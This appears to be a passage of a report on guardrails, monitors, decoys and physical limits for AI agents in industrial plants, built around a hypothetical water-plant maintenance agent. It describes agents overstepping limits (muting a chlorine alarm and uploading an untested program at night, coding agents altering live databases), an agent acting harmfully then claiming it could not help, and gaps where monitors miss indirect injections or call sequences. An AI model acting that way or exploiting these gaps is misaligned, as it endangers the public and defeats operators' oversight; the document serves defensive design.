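Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* lists what AGT cannot do, and it is more useful to a plant engineer than most vendor marketing. According to the document, checking a rule takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, but the full set of checks takes 5 to 50 milliseconds when agents on different machines exchange messages, mainly because of cryptography and the network. Microsoft warns that this may be too slow for machines whose control loops run in under 10 milliseconds. The delay is not a problem at the water plant, because the controller runs the loop and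 the agent only changes the setpoint.

AGT considers one call at a time. If the rules let an agent read a customer database and post messages, it can post the customer list, because each call is acceptable by itself. Microsoft says it is working on rules for sequences. Palo Alto Networks presents control over the sequence of an agent's actions as a defining feature of an MCP gateway, so two products called MCP gateways can differ in whether they control sequences.

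The two documents also give different impressions of how well AGT detects prompt injection. *Securing MCP* says AGT catches hostile instructions in a tool's response. The list of limitations says AGT does not detect an indirect injection that corrupts the agent's reasoning. Both could be true if the scanner recognises some injections and misses others, but a plant should plan for AGT to miss indirect injections.

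AGT also has no model of the physical world. In Microsoft's example, the rules approve a warehouse robot's move even though a person is standing at the destination. Similarly, a rule that permits doses up to 3 milligrams would permit one even when the chlorine sensor already reads 3.9. AGT logs that the agent attempted a change and that the rules allowed it, but does not verify whether the change succeeded.

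The worst failure on the list happens when someone forgets to load any rules. AGT then allows everything, and the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft's launch post (2026) described adoption as one installation command and a few lines of configuration, and a developer in a hurry might well stop before loading any rules. A strict mode refuses any call that no rule permits. AGT also refuses a call if the rule check crashes.

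### At the agent's identity and credentials

Identity products give each agent its own name and credentials, which the utility can limit or withdraw. Ping Identity (2026) calls for "explicit delegation, not impersonation". In delegation, the operator grants the maintenance agent certain rights under the agent's own name. An agent that impersonates the operator uses the operator's login and can do everything the operator can.

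An access broker for OT combines this with a gateway at the edge of the plant network. Zentera's broker ends the agent's session at that edge, inspects the prompts and tool calls, and continues on a separate connection with credentials that the agent never holds. Zentera claims that a hijacked agent then has no lasting password to steal. Xage, a competitor, grants permissions according to an agent's role, for particular equipment and for a limited period. According to Xage Security (2026), its system also considers who is behind a request, so a junior employee cannot gain extra rights by asking a powerful agent for help. The company says its controls keep working when a remote site loses its internet connection, which would matter at an unstaffed pumping station.

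These products can determine whether the maintenance agent may reach the dosing controller. Once the agent has that access, they do little to check whether 3 is the right number, unless a gateway adds a rule about it. An agent can also keep permissions it no longer needs. Microsoft notes that AGT doesn't track the credentials an agent collects, so an agent given access to email for one task may still have it during the next. The delay is again modest. In AGT, verifying a signature takes 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the first contact between two agents takes 10 to 50 milliseconds.

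### On the host computer

Security software can also run on the same computer as the agent. Xage's Agent Sentry wraps the agent and, according to the company, controls its network connections, local events and requests to the operating system. Radware has extended its monitoring to agents on developers' own computers, including Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Xage calls its protection "jailbreak-proof" and cites a demonstration with a hijacked agent. The claim is partly justified because fooling the model does not loosen limits that sit outside it, but a fooled agent can still do anything those limits permit.

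*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a November paper with a software tool of the same name, identifies 15 routes by which an agent's decision can turn into an action. It then works out which of them a control could check from each of several positions. A basic gateway covers one of the 15, and checks inside the agent's own software cover five. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles nearly everything that programs do with files and networks, and a control there could cover at least 13.

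Despite this reach, kernel monitoring reveals less about what an agent is doing. When an agent reads a file, the gateway might record that it called a tool named `read_file` on a particular path. Kernel monitoring would record only that a certain process opened that path, not the tool, session or agent involved. For the dosing command, it might show that a process had contacted the SCADA server, but not whether the process had asked for 1 milligram or 3. It would also record every unrelated program on the computer, which somebody would have to filter out.

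To check their analysis on real software, the researchers replayed 15 scripted actions on cloud servers and used an independent kernel sensor to establish what had happened. AGT's gateway combined with the agent's own permission checks caught all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, a kernel control, missed all seven tool calls and caught seven of the other eight actions. Its designers had not attached it to every event that the kernel handles, so it covered much less than a kernel control could in theory. The researchers didn't test ActPlane together with the AGT combination, but the results suggest that the two would have covered 14 of the 15 actions.

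That is good evidence for using both kinds of control, but it has limits. The scripted actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the figures for the rest come from analysis alone. An action counted as "checked" if it passed through the control, even if the control then made a bad decision about it. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions tested, so it may not run on a plant's ten-year-old engineering workstation. Nozomi Networks says that operators often cannot safely install conventional office security software on industrial computers. The company sells protection designed for those computers, so it has an interest in saying this, but few plant engineers would disagree.

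### On the industrial network and in the controller

Most industrial monitoring analyzes a copy of the network's traffic. Dragos says its sensors do so without disturbing the equipment and can decode more than 600 industrial protocols. Such a sensor at the water plant could report that the SCADA server had written the value 3 to the dosing controller. Because the command doesn't wait for the sensor, the sensor adds no delay but also can't stop the command.

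Claroty describes sensor software that builds a baseline of normal behavior for each device and user, then flags an unexpected change to a controller's program or unusual traffic between parts of the plant. This covers an intruder's agent as well as the utility's own, which no gateway does. But it only detects unusual actions, so it could miss a malicious dose of 3 milligrams after a main repair, when that dose is fairly normal.

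Some products can act on what they find. Darktrace's software can interrupt a single connection and leave the rest of the system running. Carignan concedes that a badly chosen automatic response can do more damage than the original incident. Zentera sells a device that sits directly in the path to a controller, so it can block a command without any software on the controller. The operator can choose what happens to the traffic if the device fails. Zentera does not specify in its guide how much delay the device adds.

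Monitoring inside the controller is rarer. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported on Arc Embedded, a Nozomi Networks sensor that runs in one family of Mitsubishi Electric controllers. Plants with other makes of controller cannot use it. Nozomi Networks' *Arc Embedded* explains that controllers often exchange data with their pumps and sensors over wiring that ordinary network monitors cannot read. The sensor reports changes to the controller's program, logins, the use of USB devices and data from the attached equipment. At the water plant, it might show that the dosing pump was running fast while the operator's screen showed a normal dose. Nozomi says customers can use the sensor to "detect and deter" threats, but the features the company lists all concern detection.

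### Whose command was it?

To apply a rule about agents, a monitor must first establish that an agent sent the command, and which one. This seems easy at a gateway, where every caller is a named agent, but it gets difficult further downstream.

Suppose the plant has a single SCADA account, "operator", for all shifts, and the engineer connected the agent through it because that was quickest. The SCADA log now shows the same name for the day shift, the night shift, the agent and any intruder with the password, so a rule that lets people change the dose but forbids agents to do so can't be enforced. Almost any activity also looks normal against the account's baseline, which combines a person who changes two settings a day with software that reads two hundred values a minute.

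CISA and its partners recommend, in Zentera's summary of their guidance on AI in OT, that logs record an AI system under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines, so that nobody can mistake an agent's actions for those of a service account. This advice is easy to follow and probably the most useful in this part of the field, because every later check depends on that distinction.

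Even if the agent has its own account, the account name may not reach the controller. Modbus, a 1979 protocol that many plants still use, has no field in its ordinary form for a username or password, so the controller obeys whoever sends a command. The network adds the sender's address, which helps if the write comes from a laptop that shouldn't be talking to the dosing controller. But at the water plant, the operator and the agent both go through the SCADA server, so all their commands arrive from the same address.

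Investigators can try to match the records by time. If the gateway logged the agent's call at 02:14:07 and a network sensor logged the write a third of a second later, the agent probably sent it. If the clocks differ by ten seconds and the operator was changing settings in the same minute, investigators can't be sure who sent it. Toyoda and colleagues avoided this problem for tool calls by attaching an identifier to each one, which then appeared in the control's records. A Modbus message has no room for such an identifier, so it is lost when the software translates the tool call into a write.

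The utility may not know that an agent is present. Zentera points out that Microsoft made agent features the default in its Office programs for many subscribers in April 2026, so an update could add an agent to an engineering workstation without anyone deciding to install one. An inventory of the plant's agents compiled before that change could now be incomplete. Xage says its software finds such unregistered agents.

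No inventory will include an intruder's agent. In November, Darktrace described intrusions with links to ARTEX, an attack framework in which several AI agents share the work. Darktrace's sensors recorded scanning, file downloads and unusual connections before an analyst could determine which group or framework was responsible. Both spies and criminals use ARTEX, so even identifying the framework would not have shown who was behind an attack. Much of the recorded traffic could also have come from a person using ordinary hacking tools. A defender can and should block a suspicious connection even without knowing whether an AI is at the other end. Distinguishing a person from an AI matters most for the utility's own agents, because it determines whether to reset a password or take away a tool.

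### Who has tested these products?

There is little independent evidence of how well these products work. Agent Security Index checks each listing against the vendor's website, which confirms what the vendor claims to sell, and marks the products it lists "Lab: pending". Most figures for speed and accuracy, including Lasso's five milliseconds and the results of Microsoft's 60-prompt test, come from the vendors. Vendors can also choose the attacks they demonstrate their products against, as Xage did.

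Industrial vendors cite rankings by analyst firms. Dragos and Claroty both report that Gartner named them leaders among protection platforms in 2026, and Nozomi Networks reports the same distinction from Forrester. According to Dragos, Gartner judged companies on their ability to execute and the completeness of their vision. A utility might use such a ranking to judge whether a supplier will still exist in ten years, but it would still need to test whether the product detects a bad command. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, ran a technical test in 2021, before AI agents in control rooms were a concern. It replayed an attack modelled on Triton, malware that targets safety instrumented systems, against five industrial monitoring products.

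The guardscope study is the closest thing to an independent product test for agents. Its researchers, who work at a technology company, a university and a bank, ran AGT, ActPlane and a second gateway called agentgateway, and checked each product's records against the kernel sensor. They measured coverage but left the accuracy of the products' decisions to later work. They knew of only one published test in which the attackers adapted to a monitor that enforces written rules. Progent, a research system, withstood the attacks in that test, but the test used only one attack template.

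The guardscope code is public, so a utility could run it with a control of its choice before signing a contract and learn which of the agent's actions the control checks. Testing whether the control allows the right doses and stops the wrong ones would require correctly labeled examples of both from a similar plant. Most water plants have years of ordinary commands on file but no confirmed attacks.

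## How does a guardrail decide whether to allow an action?

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, found 60 defence methods in research on agents up to October 2025. Checks that run while an agent works mostly use one or more of five techniques: written rules, comparison with past behaviour, a trained classifier, a second language model, and decoys that a benign agent should have no reason to touch.

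All five fit the same formula:

*decision = f(task, history, proposed action)*

A guardrail bases its decision on the task the operator requested, the history of everything the agent has read and done since then, and the proposed action, which is the tool call waiting at the gateway. It can allow the call, hold it until a person approves it, or block it. Published versions vary. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) computes a yes-or-no decision from the agent's proposal, the true state of the system and the written policy. It includes the true state because the agent may have incomplete information. A plant should probably do the same, so that the decision reflects the current chlorine reading whether or not the agent has seen it.

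### A program upload at night

Suppose that on Tuesday evening the operator at the water plant tells the maintenance agent, "Find out why the dosing pump is surging and fix it." The agent reads the pump's flow data, downloads the dosing controller's program and finds that the program overreacts to small changes in the chlorine reading. It writes a new version and mutes the chlorine alarm for an hour so that the restart won't set it off. At 23:40 it sends the gateway `upload_program(controller="dosing", file="dose_v8")`.

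The plant's maintenance window for program changes is nine to noon on Thursdays, when the engineer is on site and can reload the old program if the new one fails. The agent isn't malicious, and its program may well be an improvement, but the operator didn't say when to install it. The guardrail should probably hold the call until the engineer approves it. An agent following a planted instruction could send the same call with a program that doubles the dose.

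The five methods would not agree about this call.

| Method | Information it uses | Likely decision on the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Tool name, arguments, the clock | Hold |
| Learned baseline | Records of earlier calls | Hold, because uploads are rare and none came at night |
| Trained classifier | The text of the call | Allow, because the text looks routine |
| Second language model | The conversation, the plant's policies, the time | Probably hold, with a reason |
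| Decoys | Any contact with a fake asset | Allow, because the agent has touched none |

### Written rules

A written rule names a tool, sets a condition and gives a response. AgentSpec, a small programming language for such rules, splits them into a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In its notation, the plant's rule might look like this:

```
rule @hold_upload
trigger upload_program
check !in_maintenance_window
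enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule applies to any upload outside the window, and `user_inspection` holds the call until a person decides. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or make the agent's model reconsider its plan. A programmer has to supply the condition `in_maintenance_window`, a short piece of code that compares the clock with the plant's calendar. The upload at 23:40 on Tuesday therefore gets the same decision every time, and the engineer can see why.

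*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) reports tests of its rules on three kinds of system. The first was an agent that writes and runs code, which was given 25 types of risky instruction. The rules caught over 90% of the risky programs. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because the code could do no harm. The second was a simulated household robot. Without rules, it carried out between 15% and 79% of the dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, and with rules it carried out none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The third was driving software, tested in eight simulated situations that had led to an accident, a traffic violation or a stuck car. The rules prevented these outcomes in all eight.

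Checking a condition took one to three milliseconds. These are good results, but the researchers had descriptions of the hazards when they wrote the rules, so the tests show that rules can stop dangers somebody has already described. A plant has some advantage here because its engineers have usually listed the ways a pump or valve can cause harm, though they are less likely to have listed the ways an agent might bring about that harm.

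Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write the rules. For the household robot, 95.6% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Some rules were too narrow. One meant to protect critical configuration files covered only the files in the examples the model was given. Others were too broad, including one that banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. People make the same two mistakes. If the utility writes its rule for `upload_program` and later connects a general file-transfer tool that can also reach the controller, the rule is too narrow. If it forbids all changes at night, the operator can't raise the chlorine after a main breaks at two in the morning.

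### A baseline of normal behaviour

A guardrail can compare calls with a baseline of the agent's usual behavior, without a list of dangerous actions. Software records the agent's calls over some period, works out which are common, and scores each new call by how unusual it is. The utility chooses the score at which the gateway holds a call.

Suppose the maintenance agent has made 6,000 calls in six months, and four of them were uploads, all on Thursday mornings. Uploads are one call in 1,500, so if the gateway holds anything rarer than one in 1,000, it will hold Tuesday's upload but also the next legitimate one on Thursday. Taking the time into account works better. If 200 of the 6,000 calls fell within the maintenance window, uploads were one in 50 of those, so the gateway would allow an upload on Thursday and still hold one on Tuesday night. But someone has to think of including the time,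 and there will be other details that nobody thought of.

A baseline can catch behaviour that no rule mentions, such as an agent suddenly downloading the program of every controller it can reach. But an unusual action isn't necessarily harmful. After a main break, for example, everything the operator does in response is unusual. A new agent also has no history to compare against, and an update to an agent's language model can make its old history misleading.

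Agents are also harder to describe this way than the equipment they control. A controller repeats the same exchange with its sensors all day. A language model can propose different actions for the same situation and goal (He and Yu), so even a benign agent may vary its steps from one week to the next. One way around this is to learn the order of the steps as well as their frequency. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) reports that a system called TraceAegis, which learns patterns in sequences of tool calls, scores above 0.93 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. But TraceAegis needs examples that people have labelled, and part of the appeal of a baseline is that it doesn't need them.

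### A trained classifier

A classifier scores an action for each label it has learned, and the gateway acts on the highest score or on any score above a chosen limit. *Agent Action Guard* is a complete but very small example. Vadlapati assembled a dataset of 123 actions in MCP format and labelled each one safe, harmful or unethical. For instance, looking up the weather in New York is safe, while sending someone threatening messages is harmful. Each entry also has a risk level, a reason for the label and a prompt that might lead an agent to take the action.

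An existing text model first converts each new action into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A small neural network then turns the list into three scores, one for each label. A gateway runs this check on every call and blocks and logs any it classifies as harmful. The system is small enough to run on a computer at the plant, so the utility's data wouldn't have to leave the site.

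Vadlapati reports an accuracy of 90.32%. That matches 28 correct answers out of 31, and 31 examples would be a quarter of the dataset. If the test was that small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 97%. The figure is also the best result from Vadlapati's adjustments to the network's settings, and choosing the best result tends to overstate accuracy.

Vadlapati then used the classifier to grade an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The agent scored 74.67% on Harm@k, which estimates how likely an agent is to take a harmful action within its first *k* attempts. Because the classifier labeled which actions were harmful, its errors affect this score. The agent often carried out a harmful action and then replied that it couldn't help, so a filter that screened only the reply would have missed the harm.

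None of this helps a classifier much with the dosing controller. The text of the upload contains the names of a controller and a file, so it resembles the harmless entries in the dataset much more than a threat. The classifier scores the action alone, so it would give the upload the same score on Thursday morning as on Tuesday night. Vadlapati accepts that 123 entries can't represent the variety of agents' actions. The entries cover file operations, web requests, code and sensitive information, which are different kinds of problem from a program that overdoses a town's water. A classifier for a plant would need the text to include the time and the work order. It would also need labelled attacks, which most plants lack.

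### A second language model

A second language model can use much more information. The gateway sends it the operator's request, the agent's steps so far, the proposed call and the plant's policies, and the model returns a verdict with an explanation. The policies can be in plain English, so the engineer could write "No program changes outside the Thursday window without my approval" without learning a rule language.

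InfrastructureSentinel, from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, works this way. Kumar, Tripathy and colleagues, in *InfrastructureSentinel*, describe a "guardian" model that checks an agent's work at four layers:

1. **The request.** Before the agent receives a request, the guardian reads it along with the user's role, the time, the earlier conversation and the health of the system. It returns "safe" or "unsafe", a confidence score and its reasoning. The operator's request to fix the pump would pass.
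2. **The plan.** The guardian then reads the list of tools that the agent intends to use, with their arguments, and looks for forbidden tools, risky combinations and actions beyond the user's authority. At this layer it should notice that the plan includes an upload outside the window.
3. **The call.** Just before a tool runs, another check asks whether the action is still safe given live information, such as a heavy load on the target machine or a backup in progress. At the plant, this might catch an upload that was fine at noon but would now interrupt a correction to the dose.
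4. **The result.** After the action, the system compares the outcome with what it expected, records every decision, and uses the record to adjust later ones.

Kumar and colleagues compared the four-layer system with an agent that had no guardrail and one with a single language model as a filter. Their figures for the four-layer system are lower bounds.

| Attack | No guardrail | Single filter | InfrastructureSentinel |
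|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 5% | 60% | over 90% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 2% | 25% | over 85% |
| Tool poisoning (a malicious tool posing as a useful one) | 10% | 15% | over 88% |
| Command injection | 15% | 50% | over 76% |
| Breach of a policy that depends on context | 0% | 20% | over 50% |

The system wrongly blocked fewer than 10% of legitimate requests. Four layers clearly did better than one filter, but the last row is the relevant one for the upload, because a maintenance window is a policy that depends on context. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows large deletions only at weekends. InfrastructureSentinel caught just over half of the breaches of such policies, although an ordinary program can check the day without error. The plant should use a written rule to check dates and the language model for questions that a rule can't express,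 such as whether an upload is a reasonable response to "fix it".

A language model can also be misled. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which someone invents an emergency to make a destructive command seem justified. At a water plant, a real emergency would sound much the same. The researchers tested their system on tools for managing HPE's high-performance computing clusters and in a simulated company network, using commands written by experts and language models. A wrong decision in these settings can bring down a server or delete data, but neither had a physical process that kept running while the model evaluated a command. The researchers call the delay their system adds marginal and suggest storing the answers to simple policy questions to reduce it.

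Many programmers already depend on such a check. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its coding agents took too much initiative, for example by trying to alter a live database or deleting shared work after misreading an instruction. It addresses this problem with auto mode, in which a language model approves or blocks the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, individual subscribers and teams now get this check on each tool call instead of a prompt asking for permission.

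In Anthropic's own figures, reported by gu-log (2026), the first stage of the check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls. The full check lowered that rate to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, on a sample of only 52. Auto mode did much worse in an outside test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. It missed 115 of the 142 actions that went too far. The account is second-hand and the agent ran on an older model, but the set-up resembles a plant, where an agent with permission to change the tank controller will find the dosing controller right next to it.

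### Decoys

A decoy is a fake file, password, tool or machine that has no part in the plant's work. Any contact with it triggers an alert, which a gateway can turn into a hold or a block. Decoys work without interpreting the agent's ordinary calls, which is useful because harmless and hostile calls can be identical, as SC Media's *AI agents are already exploring your network* points out. Decoys on the network also work against an intruder's agent, whose calls never pass through the utility's gateway.

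Several firms sell decoys for this purpose. *Agentic attacks* (Desai, 2026), a post for the vendor Acalvio, describes planting a fake administrator account among a company's cloud accounts. A hijacked agent looking for more authority sets off an alert when it tries to use the account, which can then lead the agent to a fake system. The security firm Thinkst sells a decoy service that offers to help any agent that contacts it, then asks what the agent plans to do next. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) reports that the decoy fooled agents every time on the firm's own test networks. The agents' answers are less reliable than the alert, since one agent made up the identifying key the service asked for.

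Booz Allen's product, Guile, goes further by trying to waste the attacker's time. *Vellox Labs Guile* describes four steps: lure the agent towards fake assets, track it along a chain of bait, use up its computing budget on pointless reasoning, and block it. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* explains that Guile can do the blocking through the endpoint security and firewalls that the customer already has. Booz Allen (2026) claims that such measures cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95%. That figure comes from the company's own tests and doesn't separate the effect of the decoys from that of the blocking.

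Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, separated the effect of fixing a weakness from the effect of adding a decoy in a small laboratory experiment. A mock web service held records and accidentally revealed its real password on a debugging page. In 20 sessions with no defence, an attacking agent took the records every time. In another 20, Ghifiardi removed the page, and the agent never succeeded. In the last 20, a fake password replaced the real one. The agent again never succeeded, but in 19 sessions it used the fake and lost its access. Fixing the weakness accounted for all of the prevention, and the decoy added detection. In earlier trials, an agent had ignored decoys placed elsewhere on the service because the real password was easier to get. For the water plant, this suggests fixing the existing weakness first, then putting a decoy where an intruder would have to look.

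Attacking agents can also learn to be suspicious. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites work in which they skip machines that look like decoys.

Decoys can catch legitimate agents as well as malicious ones. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent that already had the correct password went to the debugging page, used the fake password it found there instead, and lost its access. In another trial, a legitimate agent running on a different model saw the fake password and left it alone. The usual argument for decoys is that honest users never touch them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), for example, describes a detector that adds fake tools to an agent's list, with names such as `admin_shell`, and claims "one hundred percent precision" because no legitimate request leads to them.

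If an engineer at the water plant asks an agent to list every controller on the network and one of them is a decoy, a thorough agent will contact it as part of the job. Zeltser, in *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, warns that the owner's own agent can also connect to the decoy at the start of every session unless someone has told it not to. Zeltser distinguishes listing a decoy's tools, which may only be exploration, from calling a tool with specific arguments, which shows what the agent is trying to do. That distinction would help with the engineer's inventory, but not with Ghifiardi's agent, which actually used the bait. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating contact as strong evidence rather than proof, and responding with something reversible, such as the 15-minute loss of access in the experiment.

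Rassul and Rashid's system, AgentShield, raised fewer false alarms. It gives an agent three fake tools that no legitimate task could need, such as `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`. It also plants fake credentials and checks the arguments of real tools against a list of approved values. It raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs, and it caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on one OpenAI model and all 125 on another. Much of this success came from the list of approved values, which fired 120 times on the first model, compared with 15 for the fake tools. The fake credentials never fired in the standard tests. The tests covered banking, messaging, travel and office work, where a list of approved bank accounts is easy to write. The equivalent for a dosing controller would be a list of approved programs, which would block `dose_v8` until the engineer added it.

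### When every step looks harmless

The agent read the flow data, downloaded the program, muted the alarm and then uploaded a new program. Any of these steps could be part of ordinary maintenance, and an engineer might do all four on a Thursday morning. But on Tuesday night, the same steps leave the town with an untested dosing program and no chlorine alarm. The safety system would still cut the pump's power at 4 milligrams, but a wrong dose below that could go unnoticed for up to an hour.

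Checking one call at a time, as Microsoft's toolkit does, misses this. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) reports the same gap in existing security tools for MCP. *InferD* (2026), which describes a decoy for AI servers, adds that an attacker's single request reveals little, but a session of tool calls shows a structure. This is why the formula includes the history.

AgentSpec handles sequences by letting a rule's condition depend on everything the agent has done so far. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that finds a mug, fills it with water, picks it up, finds a laptop and pours the water on it. The first four steps are harmless. Their rule checks what is underneath when the robot pours, and it covered 96 of the dangerous scenarios. The plant could likewise hold any upload that follows a muted alarm. But someone would have to think of that combination first, and the number of possible combinations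 grows quickly as the agent gets more tools.

ProbGuard, first called Pro2Guard, instead estimates how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state that an expert has defined. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. Neither action is dangerous in itself, but the risk grows the longer the robot stays away. ProbGuard reduces the situation to three yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether too much time has passed. Each combination of these facts is a state. The software counts how often the robot moved from one state to another in recorded runs. It uses these counts to calculate the probabilities of a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.

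The water plant could do this with a simulator. Call the state "muted" when the alarm is off and the old program is running, and "untested" when the alarm is off and a new program is running. The unsafe state is chlorine above 2 milligrams with the alarm off. Suppose the agent mutes the alarm in 200 simulated jobs. In 180 of them it turns the alarm back on without changing the program. In the other 20 it uploads a new program, and 15 of these end with the alarm back on while 5 end in the unsafe state. The estimated chances of finishing safely are then:

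- from "untested": 15/20 = 0.75
- from "muted": 180/200 + (20/200 × 0.75) = 0.975

If the plant requires a probability of at least 0.9, the agent may mute the alarm, but the gateway holds the upload call because it would take the agent to a state with a probability of only 0.75. No one had to write a rule about muted alarms and uploads. ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every possible move, so that an event missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero.

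The required probability strongly affects the results. In Wang and Wei's household tests, an agent without a monitor behaved unsafely in 40.6% of tasks and completed 59.4%. With a required probability of 0.9 and an order to stop at any warning, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard instead added the warning to the agent's instructions and let it reconsider, the agent behaved unsafely in 14.1% of tasks and completed 47.7%. For the dosing pump, this would mean telling the agent about the muted alarm and letting it decide whether to wait until Thursday.

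Wang and Wei also tested ProbGuard on driving software in a simulator. With a required probability of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of every violation, but the warnings came between a hundredth of a second and nearly 16 seconds ahead. At 0.5 it wrongly flagged 75% of the safe drives, and at 0.7 it flagged all of them. The safe drives covered only six scenarios, so the exact percentages mean little, but a monitor whose false-alarm rate changes this abruptly would be hard to tune at a plant.

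A Markov chain also discards any history that the present state doesn't record. If the agent read a suspicious manual an hour ago and no state includes that fact, the estimate for the upload stays at 0.75. Wang and Wei name this limitation as a main threat to their results. They learned each model from 30 recorded runs, whereas the strongest statistical guarantee for the household tasks would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs. These tests resemble a plant more closely than a list of bank accounts does, because they involve movement, delay and physical damage. However, they took place in simulation, and the driving software wasn't a language-model agent.

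### Using the methods together

A gateway can run several of these checks on the same call, and their order matters. He and Yu's prototype, which guards cloud infrastructure, first checks the agent's proposal against written policy, then checks whether it is consistent with the agent's stated reasons. In their benchmark, the policy check blocked 93% of unsafe proposals and the consistency check rejected the remaining 7%. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds. The agent at the water plant would have passed the consistency check, since a new program is a sensible way to fix a surging pump, but a check against the calendar would have stopped it.

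At the plant, the calendar rule and a list of approved programs should be checked first, because they are fast and give the same answer every time. A language model can then assess the calls that no rule covers, and its input should include any unusual score from the baseline or recent contact with a decoy. The model should be able to change an "allow" to a "hold", but not to override the calendar rule. Otherwise, a convincing story about an emergency would be enough to get the program installed. This arrangement causes more interruptions. If two checks each wrongly hold 5% of legitimate calls, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they hold nearly 10%.

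## Can limits on the physical process replace judgements of intent?

Most checks at a gateway rely on guessing whether an action belongs to the agent's job. A plant can avoid the guess by forbidding dangerous effects, whoever requests them, as the water plant's safety system already does for chlorine above 4 milligrams per litre. Such limits protected machinery long before AI agents existed, and they are probably the best defence against the worst outcomes. They can't fully replace judgements of intent, because an agent can do a lot of harm without exceeding them and some legitimate work has to exceed them.

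### Removing write access

The strictest limit is to give the agent no write access. CISA and its partners give the example of a maintenance system that reads plant data and only produces recommendations. They also prefer that the plant push data to the AI, so that the AI never needs a standing connection into the OT network. Where the data has to reach the office network, they recommend a one-way transfer.

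A plant can enforce the one-way rule in hardware. An optical link with a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the office side cannot carry a command back, even if the sender has a valid password. A read-only account gives weaker protection, because someone can change its permissions.

An agent without write access can still affect the plant through the operator. If the operator enters every value the agent recommends without thinking about it, the agent effectively has write access, with a short delay.

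### Ranges, rates and interlocks

If an agent does need to write, the plant can restrict what it writes. A hard range might keep the chlorine setpoint between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre. A rate limit restricts how fast the setpoint may change. At 0.1 milligrams per litre per hour, a move from 1 to 2 would take ten hours, which gives the next shift a chance to notice. An interlock blocks an action unless a set condition is met. For example, it can stop the dosing pump from running unless water is flowing past it.

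A rule over tool calls can set the same numerical limits, but it only applies to agents that use the gateway. He and Yu likewise assume that every change to the system passes through their control layer, which would be false if an intruder wrote directly to the dosing controller. A limit set closer to the physical equipment applies to more people and programs.

| Where the limit sits | Whose commands it binds | What would remove it |
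|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Agents connected to the gateway | An edit to the gateway's rules |
| SCADA server | The operator and the agent | A change to the server's settings |
| Controller's program | Anyone who sends a setpoint | A new controller program |
| Safety instrumented system | Everyone, including whoever programs the controller | A change to the safety system, or a bypass |
| The equipment itself | Everyone | Physical work, such as fitting a larger pump |

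Range limits can also allow commands that the plant can't carry out. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, give the example of a temperature target that is within its range but unreachable because the cooling is already at full power. A symbolic check, which compares a proposal with a list of permitted states and equipment, would accept the target. A simulation would reject it, because it applies the change to a model of the plant in its present state and calculates what happens next. The simulation takes longer, which leaves time for fewer attempts.

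In the design by Vyas and colleagues, the language model proposes an action but has no authority to carry it out. If the check rejects the proposal, the model receives the reason and tries again. After a fixed number of failures, a conventional fallback takes over. They give no performance figures and advise against the design for processes that need a reaction within milliseconds.

Other designs check more than the value of a setpoint. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes agents that plan recoveries from equipment faults, with checks that include how fast, how far and how often a valve or motor may move. Without such checks, an agent could wear out a pump by repeatedly switching it on and off while every value it sent stayed within range. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) covers machines that process thin material as it passes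 between rollers. Its filter tests each change in simulation first and rejects even changes within the limits if they make the machine harder to control.

### A trusted controller in reserve

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, a system called Auto GCAS took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

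*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in which a simple trusted controller takes over from one that nobody can fully verify. The most common form, the Simplex architecture, has a main controller, a backup and a monitor that switches between them. The main controller can be a person, an ordinary program or an AI. The monitor works the same way in each case because it checks only the state of the system and the command.

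At the water plant, an agent might adjust the chlorine dose every few minutes to save money. If the chlorine was heading out of bounds, a monitor would switch to the backup, the old fixed program that holds it at 1 milligram. The engineer would have to verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly, but not again each time a vendor updated the agent's language model.

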